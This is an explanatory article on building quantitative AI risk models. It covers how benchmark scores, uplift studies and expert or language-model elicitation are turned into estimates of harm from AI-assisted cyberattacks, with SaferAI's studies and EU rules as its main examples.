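# Capability evaluations and uplift studies as inputs to quantitative AI risk models

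## How a risk model turns evidence into an estimate of harm

Analysts use a quantitative AI risk model to estimate how much harm to expect from a particular misuse or failure of AI. They break the route to harm into steps, give each step a probability, and combine these probabilities with the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The result is in units such as dollars or deaths per year, so a regulator can compare it with a legal limit or with the risks of other industries.

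Banks, insurers and nuclear engineers have long worked this way. The practice is young in AI, and specialists supply most of the numbers from judgement because few records link real harm to AI use. Other measurements are more plentiful, as developers and outside researchers run benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with set scoring), simulate attacks, compare people working with AI against people working without it, and collect records of real misuse. Whether these results can replace judgement depends on which number in the risk model each can supply and how closely the test resembles the real attack.

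### Scenario, likelihood and severity

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of risk from safety engineering, where the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick described it in 1981 as the combination of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A dangerous capability is a hazard, or source of risk, rather than any of these three things, much as a flammable liquid is a hazard whether or not anyone stores it near a flame.

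A scenario describes one specific way harm can happen, with a given kind of attacker, target and method. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario names the initiating event, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. Without that much detail, it is unclear which event a probability refers to, and ten experts who estimate the chance of "an AI-enabled cyber disaster" may have ten different events in mind.

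The choice of scenarios is also a source of error. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used existing lists of attackers, targets and attack types for cyber crime to generate 560 combinations. They kept a small set, partly because such attacks have been common in the past. They concede that this favours known attacks and would probably leave out an AI agent that used a new kind of self-spreading program against self-driving cars. They accept the gap because they look only 12 months ahead, which would be a weaker justification in a model with a longer horizon.

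### The nuclear precedent

Reactor safety went through the same change from qualitative argument to calculation. Regulators at first argued that even the worst accident would have practically no consequences for the public, because physical barriers would contain any release. In 1966 experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. From then on regulators had to argue that severe accidents were possible but improbable enough, and they needed probabilities to do so.

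The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic attempt to estimate the risk of nuclear reactor accidents in 1975, in report WASH-1400. Its analysts used event trees, which start from an initiating failure and branch at each safety system that may work or fail, and fault trees, which start from the accident and trace back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. One technical adviser had questioned at the outset whether anyone should attempt the study before knowing how to do it, and the published report drew intense criticism. In 1978, a review group concluded that the stated error bounds were far too narrow and that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew part of its endorsement of the report in January 1979.

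The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, through a chain of seemingly minor events. WASH-1400 had identified this kind of sequence as the main contributor to risk, while regulators had concentrated on large, sudden failures. After the accident, probabilistic assessment became a foundation of nuclear regulation, with numerical benchmarks such as a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

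The precedent suggests that a calculation can correctly identify the main sources of danger even when its absolute numbers are poor. It applies only partly to AI, because a valve has a failure record and does not adapt, whereas an attacker learns. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, where the first hundred failures inform the design of the next attempt. An analyst who treats all attempts as independent draws from one distribution will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

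### The formula and a worked example

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of how often someone sets the chain of events in motion, how probable it is that the whole chain completes, and how much harm results. For deliberate misuse they split the first term in two, because AI could increase attacks either by drawing in new attackers or by letting existing ones work faster. This gives four factors:

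Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × damage per success

In an invented scenario, 100 criminal groups each attack small firms 10 times a year. An attack must get through three steps in order, and each successful attack costs the victim $200,000. The middle column of the table gives the baseline value of each quantity, when attackers have no useful AI help. The right-hand column shows the values after an AI system has made the second step easier and changed nothing else.

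| Quantity | Baseline | With AI help at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 10 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Step 2 succeeds, given step 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Step 3 succeeds, given steps 1 and 2 | 25% | 25% |
| All steps succeed | 5% | 7.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 50 | 75 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $15 million |

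Uplift is the change from the baseline that access to the AI system causes. Here it is 20 percentage points at the second step, 2.5 points for the attack as a whole, and $5 million a year in expected harm. Because the factors multiply, raising success at the second step from 40% to 60% multiplies expected harm by the same ratio, 1.5. The same 20-point gain at the third step would raise success there from 25% to 45% and expected harm to $18 million a year, while at the first step it would raise expected harm to only $14 million. A gain of a given size therefore matters most at a bottleneck, a step where attackers often fail or spend much of their effort.

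Each step's probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps, which is easy to get wrong when the numbers come from tests. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 yearly attempts pass the first step and 200 of those 500 pass the second, so the second step's probability is 40%. Suppose evaluators instead tested the second step on all 1,000, including the weaker half that would have failed the first, and 250 passed. They would report 25%, and the formula would give an expected harm of $6.25 million instead of the true $10 million. Evaluators can also overestimate the probability if they start every participant at the second step with a perfect result from the first, because participants may then succeed more often than attackers who rely on their own imperfect work.

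Real attackers also have alternatives. If an attacker can try two independent methods for the second step, each with a 40% chance of success, the step fails only when both fail, so its probability of success rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. An analyst who overlooks a method understates the risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their first models contain no term for routes that nobody thought of.

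The four factors can also influence one another. Easier attacks may tempt more people to try. If the higher success rate in the example drew in 20 more groups, the estimate would rise from the table's $15 million to $18 million. A calculation that held the number of actors fixed would miss the extra $3 million. Murray and colleagues say they left this link out for simplicity. Defenders may also respond to losses by spending more on protection, which would reduce the harm.

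Fifty thefts of $200,000 and a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster have the same expected harm, $10 million, though few governments would treat them alike. For that reason, Murray and colleagues estimate a distribution of harm rather than a single figure. They collect a range for every quantity, draw random values from those ranges many times, and recalculate the result for each draw, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The resulting distribution supports statements of the form "there is an X% probability that annual damage exceeds $Y". The ranges cover the experts' uncertainty about the average, but not how widely individual attacks vary around it. Murray and colleagues expect to underestimate the total where rare, enormous losses dominate, and they recommend a separate model for such cases.

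Baselines need their own evidence, which Murray and colleagues take from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. They also have a specialist review each scenario. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer can catch a planted error, but it involves one person and doesn't show much about whether the unaltered estimates were right. Baselines also become outdated, because as attackers adopt AI, new data on attacks without it become scarce and the comparison relies more on old records. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline of this kind.

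### Which quantities a test can reach

An evaluator can watch an attempt at a task and record whether it succeeded, how long it took and what it cost. Success rates correspond to the step probabilities in a risk model. Time and cost can affect the number of attempts, since a group that needs two days for work that used to take a week could attack more often. Whether it would depends on profits, the supply of easy targets and the fear of arrest, and a test of the task includes none of these.

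Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work Murray and colleagues discuss, define a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then measure how far AI lowers the cost of that step. Murray and colleagues prefer to use probabilities. They argue that cost mixes time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another, while probabilities combine by fixed rules. They grant that cost may be a simpler way to define uplift.

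Researchers can learn little from experiments about the number of actors, because it depends on intent and they have no sample of the people who might turn to crime or terrorism if it became easier. Damage per successful attack is almost as hard to study this way, because it depends on the victim's backups, the size of the ransom and the speed of the response. Analysts have to estimate both from crime statistics, incident records and judgement.

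These unmeasured factors affect the estimate as much as the measured ones do. If the true number of groups in the example were 200, baseline harm would be $20 million, an error twice as large as the whole effect of AI at the second step. Even a very precise trial of one step therefore does not make the final dollar figure precise. It can, however, establish the ratio of harm with AI to harm without it, as long as AI leaves the actors, attempts and damage unchanged. Those factors then cancel, and a rise from 40% to 60% at the second step multiplies harm by 1.5 whatever their values. Tests are thus more useful to a regulator for estimating how much worse an AI system makes a scenario than for estimating how bad the scenario is.

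### Three uses of a test result

A test result can enter a risk model in three ways, and each requires something different of the test. The least demanding is to use the result as an indicator, meaning indirect evidence for some quantity in the model. For example, an expert who knows that a system solves the hardest puzzles in a programming benchmark may revise an estimate of what criminals could do with that system, even though the benchmark contains no step of a real attack. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores this way and link them to the attack step through expert elicitation (a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from specialists). The test only has to be informative, because the expert still supplies the number that goes into the formula.

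A result can also serve as a direct estimate. If 40% of unaided participants and 60% of participants with AI complete a realistic version of the second step, an analyst can enter both figures in the table unchanged. That cell then needs no expert estimate, but the analyst has to make two strong assumptions: that the tasks and conditions closely match the real step (representativeness), and that the result holds in real use by attackers under pressure (transfer). If there is a mismatch, someone still has to judge how far to adjust the figures.

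The remaining use of evidence is to check predictions. Experts may forecast a 60% chance of success at a step before a trial finds 45%, or a risk model may imply 75 successful attacks in a year when records show about 50. Murray and colleagues give the example of a predicted tenfold rise in damage. If consistent yearly statistics then show no effect, that is significant evidence against the model, and its builders should review both the estimates and the choice of variables. Almost any data could be consistent with a forecast that risk will rise "significantly". A correct total is weaker support for a model than it appears, since an overestimate of the number of actors can offset an underestimate of their success rate. An analyst who has used a trial to set a step's probability needs other data to test it.

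### Why a capability threshold is not a risk estimate

AI companies base their own safety rules mainly on capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading AI developers, describes the common pattern. A company specifies in advance a capability that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training build a biological weapon. It then tests whether a new system has that capability. If the system does, the company applies safeguards or, under some companies' frameworks, further assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

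Such a threshold covers how much an AI system could help an attacker at one or more steps. It leaves out the formula's figures for actors, attempts and damage. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Suppose a company sets its threshold at AI help that raises the second step to 60%. A system at the threshold would get the same test result whether 100 groups were active or 10, but expected harm would be $15 million with 100 groups and $1.5 million with 10. Thresholds for single capabilities can also miss a combined effect. If AI raised each of the three steps by only 10 points, to 60%, 50% and 35%, the overall chance of success would rise from 5% to 10.5%, and expected harm with 100 groups would rise to $21 million.

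The American aviation regulator sets a threshold for risk itself. It requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert into one such event per 114,155 aircraft-years. A weakness in any part of the aircraft could cause engineers to miss that target, and they can choose which parts to strengthen to meet it.

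Capability thresholds are useful because a company can test for a capability before release, when there is no harm to count, without guessing the number of terrorists. Arithmetic also supports what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, in which evaluators check whether a system removes an obstacle that experts regard as decisive. An attack that requires several steps cannot succeed more often than its least likely step. If the third step stays at 25%, help with the other steps cannot raise the attack's chance of success above 25%. But in the example, a 25% chance of success would mean an estimated harm of $50 million a year, five times the baseline, so an intact bottleneck is reassuring only if attackers very rarely get past it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, that tools released later may help a system overcome it, and that an attacker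 may combine two systems with complementary strengths.

The same document describes two other kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new system's benchmark scores with those of a system already judged safe, so any error in that earlier judgement carries over. In a threat simulation, novices carry out a safe imitation of a core sequence of steps, with and without AI, and evaluators compare how often they succeed. This comes closest to the formula, but it estimates only the probability term. Whoever sets the threshold must still have some view of the other terms, and a risk model makes that view explicit so that others can dispute it.

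### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules now call for both kinds of assessment. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may demonstrate compliance by other means and that the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026. The part of the code that covers these assessments applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

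Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk, including cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They then carry out risk modelling using "at least state-of-the-art" methods that build on those scenarios. The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise; Touzet and colleagues use the term more broadly. A separate measure on risk estimation requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so either a probability distribution or a score of "moderate" could satisfy the text.

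The chapter returns to capabilities when it sets out how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories define measurable tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. They also apply a safety margin that allows for the past accuracy of similar assessments and for possible errors, including evaluators' failure to bring out a model's full abilities. A company could therefore comply by using a capability threshold as its main criterion and adding a risk estimate expressed in words, if it can justify how the two keep risk acceptable.

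The European Commission is more exacting about the quality of evaluations. Results must have internal validity, meaning that they are accurate within the test setting and free of flaws such as small samples or test questions that leaked into the training data. They must also be reproducible and have external validity, the chapter's term for transfer, which means that evaluators have to calibrate a test so that its results represent the model's behaviour outside it. Companies may show this by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from real conditions. Evaluators must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. The chapter prescribes no method for turning a documented difference from real conditions into a correction to a probability, but a company must update its report to the regulator when developments materially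 undermine the external validity of its evaluations and, with it, the case that the risk is acceptable.

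## Benchmark scores translated into risk by experts

SaferAI, whose formula combines actors, attempts, step probabilities and damage, relies on experts to adjust test results for the differences between tests and real conditions. Its researchers describe what an AI system can do on a benchmark, then ask experts how likely an attacker with such a system would be to complete a given step. They tried this on a single step in a pilot published in March 2025, and on complete scenarios in a larger study that December.

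### A pilot with one step and five puzzles

In the pilot for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used a scenario in which a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. They studied only the probability that the group develops and deploys working malware once the phishing has succeeded. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the baseline for this probability at 25%.

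They described the AI's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks. These are security puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text by analysing or breaking into software. Each task has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from a few minutes to about a day. AI systems rarely solve a slow task while failing the quicker ones, so a single task can stand for a level of ability.

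The researchers picked five tasks relevant to malware, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the attacker's probability of success if that were the hardest task the AI could solve. They told the experts to assume that the attacker had full access to the AI, regardless of the developer's safeguards.

Of 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted and seven completed the exercise. The researchers dropped two of the seven, who had misread the question. The two-hour online workshop split the participants into two groups that saw the same material. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to read the description, write down an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it. The table gives the final estimates of the remaining five experts.

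| First solve time of hardest task solved | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

On the easiest task, everybody's estimate was close to the baseline. On the hardest, group A thought the AI would roughly triple the attacker's chances and group B thought it would raise them by half. The mean estimate is 58%, which nobody in either group would have defended. If the other factors stay the same, expected harm differs between the groups by the same proportion as these estimates, although both groups had read the same benchmark result.

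The two groups had interpreted the puzzles differently. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B answered that the puzzles are isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well. Murray and colleagues call this distance between an evaluation result and its real-world meaning the inference gap. They concluded that more puzzles of the same kind would not close it, and recommended tests closer to the attack itself, with uplift studies as their main example.

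The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks. One member of group A raised their estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after hearing from colleagues who favoured about 60%. A member of group B noted that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. With three people in one group and two in the other, the split between the groups could reflect a wider disagreement among specialists or just who was persuasive in each group.

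Other weaknesses were easier to fix. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well defended the company was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once.

### Nine scenarios and their steps

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method from one step to nine full scenarios. They graded attackers on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from level 1 (hobbyists) to level 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). They favoured attacks that have been common in the past and kept only realistic, distinct scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of that last criterion, the results cannot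 show how often AI helps across cyber crime as a whole.

The researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are objectives such as getting into a network, gaining higher access rights (privilege escalation) or moving from one machine to others (lateral movement), and the techniques for achieving each one. The researchers counted a tactic as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Where they had little data or knowledge about the methods, as with state attackers, they specified only the tactics rather than guess at techniques.

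They decided against a finer approach, mapping every route through one specific computer network, because no single network represents a whole class of victims, data at that level are scarce, and experts would have had too many questions to answer. The coarser approach makes each question harder. An attacker may move between machines several times, and a method that worked once will probably work again, but the expert has to give one probability for all of those moves. The approach also treats each step as either a success or a failure, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who doesn't.

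This method does not work for some steps. Attackers almost always gather some information about a target, but its quality varies. The researchers therefore set the probability of such preparatory steps at 100% in several scenarios and counted any improvement in quality at later steps. Those scenarios have no separate input for a measurement of how much AI helps with reconnaissance.

The baselines combine figures from police and government agencies, security companies and the specialist press. They assume that any AI the attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task under consideration. Much of the data covered the preceding two or three years, before most attackers had taken up AI. The data do not fit the assumption perfectly, since OpenAI's GPT-4o already solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024.

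### From two dozen benchmarks to two

For the December study, Murray and colleagues needed benchmarks that could measure systems well beyond those of 2025. They examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and looked for ones that the best systems were not yet close to solving, that other researchers trusted, and whose tasks resembled parts of an attack. They also had to be able to rank the tasks by difficulty. They rejected multiple-choice tests as unrealistic, and they rejected benchmarks marked by another AI system because changing the marker would change what a score means.

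The researchers chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, and an AI system has to detect, exploit or patch them. In late 2025, the best results the researchers used were 12.5% on BountyBench and 55% on Cybench. They generally linked steps that involve cryptography or the inventive use of tools to Cybench, and steps that involve breaking into working systems to BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, although several of the scenarios begin with deception.

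BountyBench has no equivalent of first solve time, and the size of the bounty was a poor guide to difficulty. The researchers therefore had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: scoring each task separately, estimating how long a human would need, repeatedly picking the easiest task left, and repeatedly picking the hardest. They merged the four lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in each list and adds them up. A cybersecurity expert then ranked a subset of the tasks as a check.

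Murray and colleagues took five tasks from each ranking, spread over the range of difficulty. They asked experts the same question about each: if an AI system can solve tasks up to this one, how likely is the attacker to succeed at this step? In their methodology paper, they define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, while failing or making mistakes on most harder tasks. They also encouraged experts to consider what such a system could probably do beyond the skills the task requires.

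This design reduces a benchmark result to one point on a scale. Real systems do not solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, so the researchers had to approximate when choosing the task that best represented the AI of late 2025. Each factor also depends on only one benchmark. With five tasks from each of two benchmarks, an expert would have to consider 25 combinations for every factor instead of five tasks.

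### How the experts gave their estimates

Both studies followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. Participants investigate the question and make a private estimate, discuss the reasons for their differences, and estimate again in private. The organisers then combine the second set of estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and participants do not have to agree.

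For the December study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, in which a level 3 criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. Superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually well in the past, led the discussion.

Every answer consisted of four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. In each round, every expert estimated ten of the scenario's factors at five levels of ability, giving 50 answers, each with written reasons. The researchers left out factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more because AI had little room to raise them.

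The single scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, all nine scenarios would have cost $90,000, which is not much for a regulator or a large AI company. The supply of experts is probably a tighter limit than money, since 34 of the 43 approached did not take part.

### From ranges to a distribution of harm

An expert's four numbers do not yet define a probability for every possible value, so the researchers fit a curve to them. For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve confined to values between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at the best guess *m* and its mean fixed at

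mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the fitted curve for the number of criminal groups runs from 100 to 400 and peaks at 150, its mean is (100 + 600 + 400) / 6, or about 183. The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above that guess than below it. Expected harm therefore depends on the width and lopsidedness of an expert's range as well as on the best guess.

In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer picks one expert at random and draws the value of every factor from that expert's curves. This preserves the relationships between each expert's estimates. For example, if one expert expects 200 groups to attack once each with a 60% chance of success, and another expects 100 groups with a 40% chance, their totals are 120 and 40 successful attacks, with an average of 80. Mixing their answers would add two combinations that neither expert believes in,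 200 groups at 40% and 100 groups at 60%, and lower the average to 75.

The final distribution therefore still shows the experts' disagreements. The calculation treats several factors as independent for a given expert and level of AI ability. This simplification matters more when analysts combine estimates with measurements.

### Estimates for the AI of late 2025

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than at the baseline. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight, the researchers simulated experts by instructing a language model to answer as a cybersecurity specialist.

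| Attacker level | Target | Attack | Estimated harm against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and email fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Theft and resale of login details | Higher |
| 3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding services with traffic | Higher |
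| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 | Government, defence and communications | Espionage | Lower |

The two decreases look odd, because an attacker who finds AI unhelpful can choose not to use it. Murray and colleagues offer two complementary explanations. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower the mean. Suppose the baseline for damage runs from $1 million to $20 million with a best guess of $2 million, and a simulated expert's range with AI runs from $1 million to $5 million with a best guess of $3 million. The best guess rises by half, but the mean, calculated with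 the formula above, falls from $4.8 million to $3 million. At least part of each decrease may therefore come from how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

The researchers also modelled saturation, where the AI solves every task in both benchmarks. Estimated harm rose again, to well above the level for late 2025. They did not find that AI consistently helped unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

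They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, to divide each increase among the four factors. When the factors are simply multiplied together, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If AI quadrupled the number of attackers and doubled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, and the first change would get two-thirds of the credit because log 4 is twice log 2. No single factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts gave the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure as reasons.

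In the scenario that human experts estimated, privilege escalation stopped more attacks than lateral movement did without AI, but fewer with the AI of late 2025. The comparison uses each step's share of the logarithm of the overall success probability, so less likely steps count for more. In the worked example, where the steps have success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, the second step accounts for 31% of the total, but only 20% once AI raises its probability to 60%. If the experts are right, evaluators who use old attacks to choose which step to test may pick one that AI has already made easier.

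Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. That caution seems right, and it also applies to the count of seven out of nine. The researchers chose the scenarios partly because they expected AI to help, they used a language model to make the estimates for most of them, and nobody has yet checked the outputs against records of real incidents.

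### Where the human experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while the spread in their step probabilities stayed about the same from the easiest task to the hardest. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. The contrast is still a problem for anyone who hopes to replace judgement with tests, because the step probabilities are much easier to test than the quantities on which the experts differed most.

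The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean. The correlation between range width and distance from the mean, calculated separately for each expert, averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8. Some experts were evidently no less sure when they disagreed with the group. These correlations don't measure accuracy, since the whole group could have been wrong.

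Some answers showed lapses of attention. One expert gave a figure for the AI-assisted case that was only a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. With nine participants, slips like these can change the result.

The experts' estimates of harm rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. They may have considered BountyBench's real vulnerabilities a better guide to real attacks than Cybench's puzzles. But the five BountyBench tasks may also span a wider range of difficulty, so that each harder task represents a larger gain in ability. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

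For the human estimates, more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below the mean total harm, because a small number of very high outcomes pulled the mean up. An expected annual loss calculated this way depends heavily on how high a few experts set the top of their ranges, which is also the part of an estimate that people find hardest to judge.

### Simulated experts

Nine scenarios with dozens of factors and five levels of ability require thousands of estimates. To produce them, Murray and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles. One profile in the methodology paper was a leader of simulated attacks who cares about what works in practice. The prompts told the model to work out what solving the benchmark task involves, propose a range, look for over- or underconfidence, and consider whether the result was plausible in the real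 world. They used a single round of estimates because letting the simulated experts revise their answers did not noticeably improve them. A human expert then reviewed all the values for AI-assisted attacks to catch implausible ones.

The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so halving the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage reduces the total to one-eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were in some places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

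The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were profiles of the same model. The humans' ranges widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable than any existing system, but the simulated experts' ranges did not. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, which is inconsistent because a system that solves the harder task can by definition also solve the easier one. The researchers suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant a task was to the step, or that its estimates may have reflected difficulty more accurately than their ranking did.

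In earlier tests, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts could pick up signs of difficulty in Cybench task descriptions and responded sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended. Their reasoning also closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. These tests show that the simulated experts are coherent and somewhat like human ones, but not that they are accurate, since a language model trained on specialists' writing could share their mistakes. For the eight scenarios without human estimates, the close match between simulated and human probabilities elsewhere is somewhat reassuring, but the totals may well be too low.

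### Why the researchers used benchmarks

Murray and colleagues say that ideally the field would measure the quantities directly, for instance in controlled studies that compare the success of attacks with and without AI. But they say such studies are expensive, and some are impossible because nobody can recruit the most capable state hackers and have them attack espionage targets. They add that uplift studies measure existing systems, so they cannot show what more capable successors would do.

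The methodology paper adds that results for one system soon become obsolete. Running a benchmark on each new system takes few resources, and once experts have estimated the risk at each level of ability, an analyst can use the new system's level to find its risk. The experts' estimates, which take the most resources to produce, can therefore be reused for new systems, unlike the results of a trial of one particular system.

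This is a good reason to have both kinds of evidence, but a weaker reason to think that elicitation can replace trials. The table of expert answers also goes out of date as defenders change their systems and criminals change their methods, and it has no entries above the hardest task. Its advantage for future systems depends on the human experts' guesses about abilities that no one has observed, where their ranges were widest. A trial could test one point on the experts' scale. If nine experts say that an AI at a certain level raises the chance of success at a step from 40% to 60%, a study with a system at that level can show whether they are roughly right, which helps in judging how far to trust their estimates for higher levels. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest registering their predictions before cyber uplift studies take place.

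### One overall question or many narrow ones

A more basic objection is that the decomposition may be unnecessary. A critic of the method has argued that experts would probably do better if someone gave them everything known about a new AI system and asked them directly how much annual damage to expect. Benchmark scores carry only a small part of that information. The critic doubts, for example, that the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic system released to selected users in 2026, are very informative about its impact.

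On this view, multiplication is also less useful here than in a nuclear plant. Experts who answer the overall question can allow for high profits attracting more attackers, defenders spending more as losses mount, and governments stepping in, whereas a fixed formula includes only what its designers put in it. Agreement on the narrow questions may even mislead, because experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps combine, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement.

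SaferAI's researchers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. They cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down improved estimates, though they acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to this kind of risk. People answering a broad question may also have different attacks in mind, so their answers can differ even if they don't disagree. A single total also doesn't show a defender which step to strengthen.

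They also concede that they do not know whether the accuracy gained on narrow questions is lost when the estimates are multiplied, and that the fixed number of attacks per group is a serious weakness. The methodology paper had already acknowledged that splitting a step into sub-questions can lose knowledge. An expert may know from experience how often state hackers get into a network but be unable to list all the ways they do it, so a list will omit some. If experts picture different methods when they answer the sub-questions, the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen.

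The pilot's evidence contradicts the reply on one point. Its question was very narrow, covering a single step by one type of attacker, yet the experts still split into camps at 38% and at 70% or more. Narrow questions may prevent some misunderstandings, but they do not resolve disagreement about what a benchmark means.

Neither side has tested its method against outcomes, so it is unclear which is more accurate. However accurate the experts are, though, the decomposition lets readers see how a measurement affects the total. If a trial finds a 45% success rate at one step, that figure can replace the estimate for the step. An expert who gives only an overall figure may take the same trial into account, but nobody can tell how much weight it received. The researchers would like to ask both kinds of question in future and use the overall answers to find where their breakdown is unrealistic.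 This seems the best approach, since a large gap between the two totals would suggest that the formula is incomplete or that the experts overlooked something.

### Extending the method to biological risk

SaferAI has since begun to add other evidence to its cyber scenarios, including attacks by AI systems on simulated networks, records of how the systems behaved during tests, and incident databases. It plans a more qualitative approach for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It has also started to apply the quantitative method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where it could measure harm in casualties instead of dollars.

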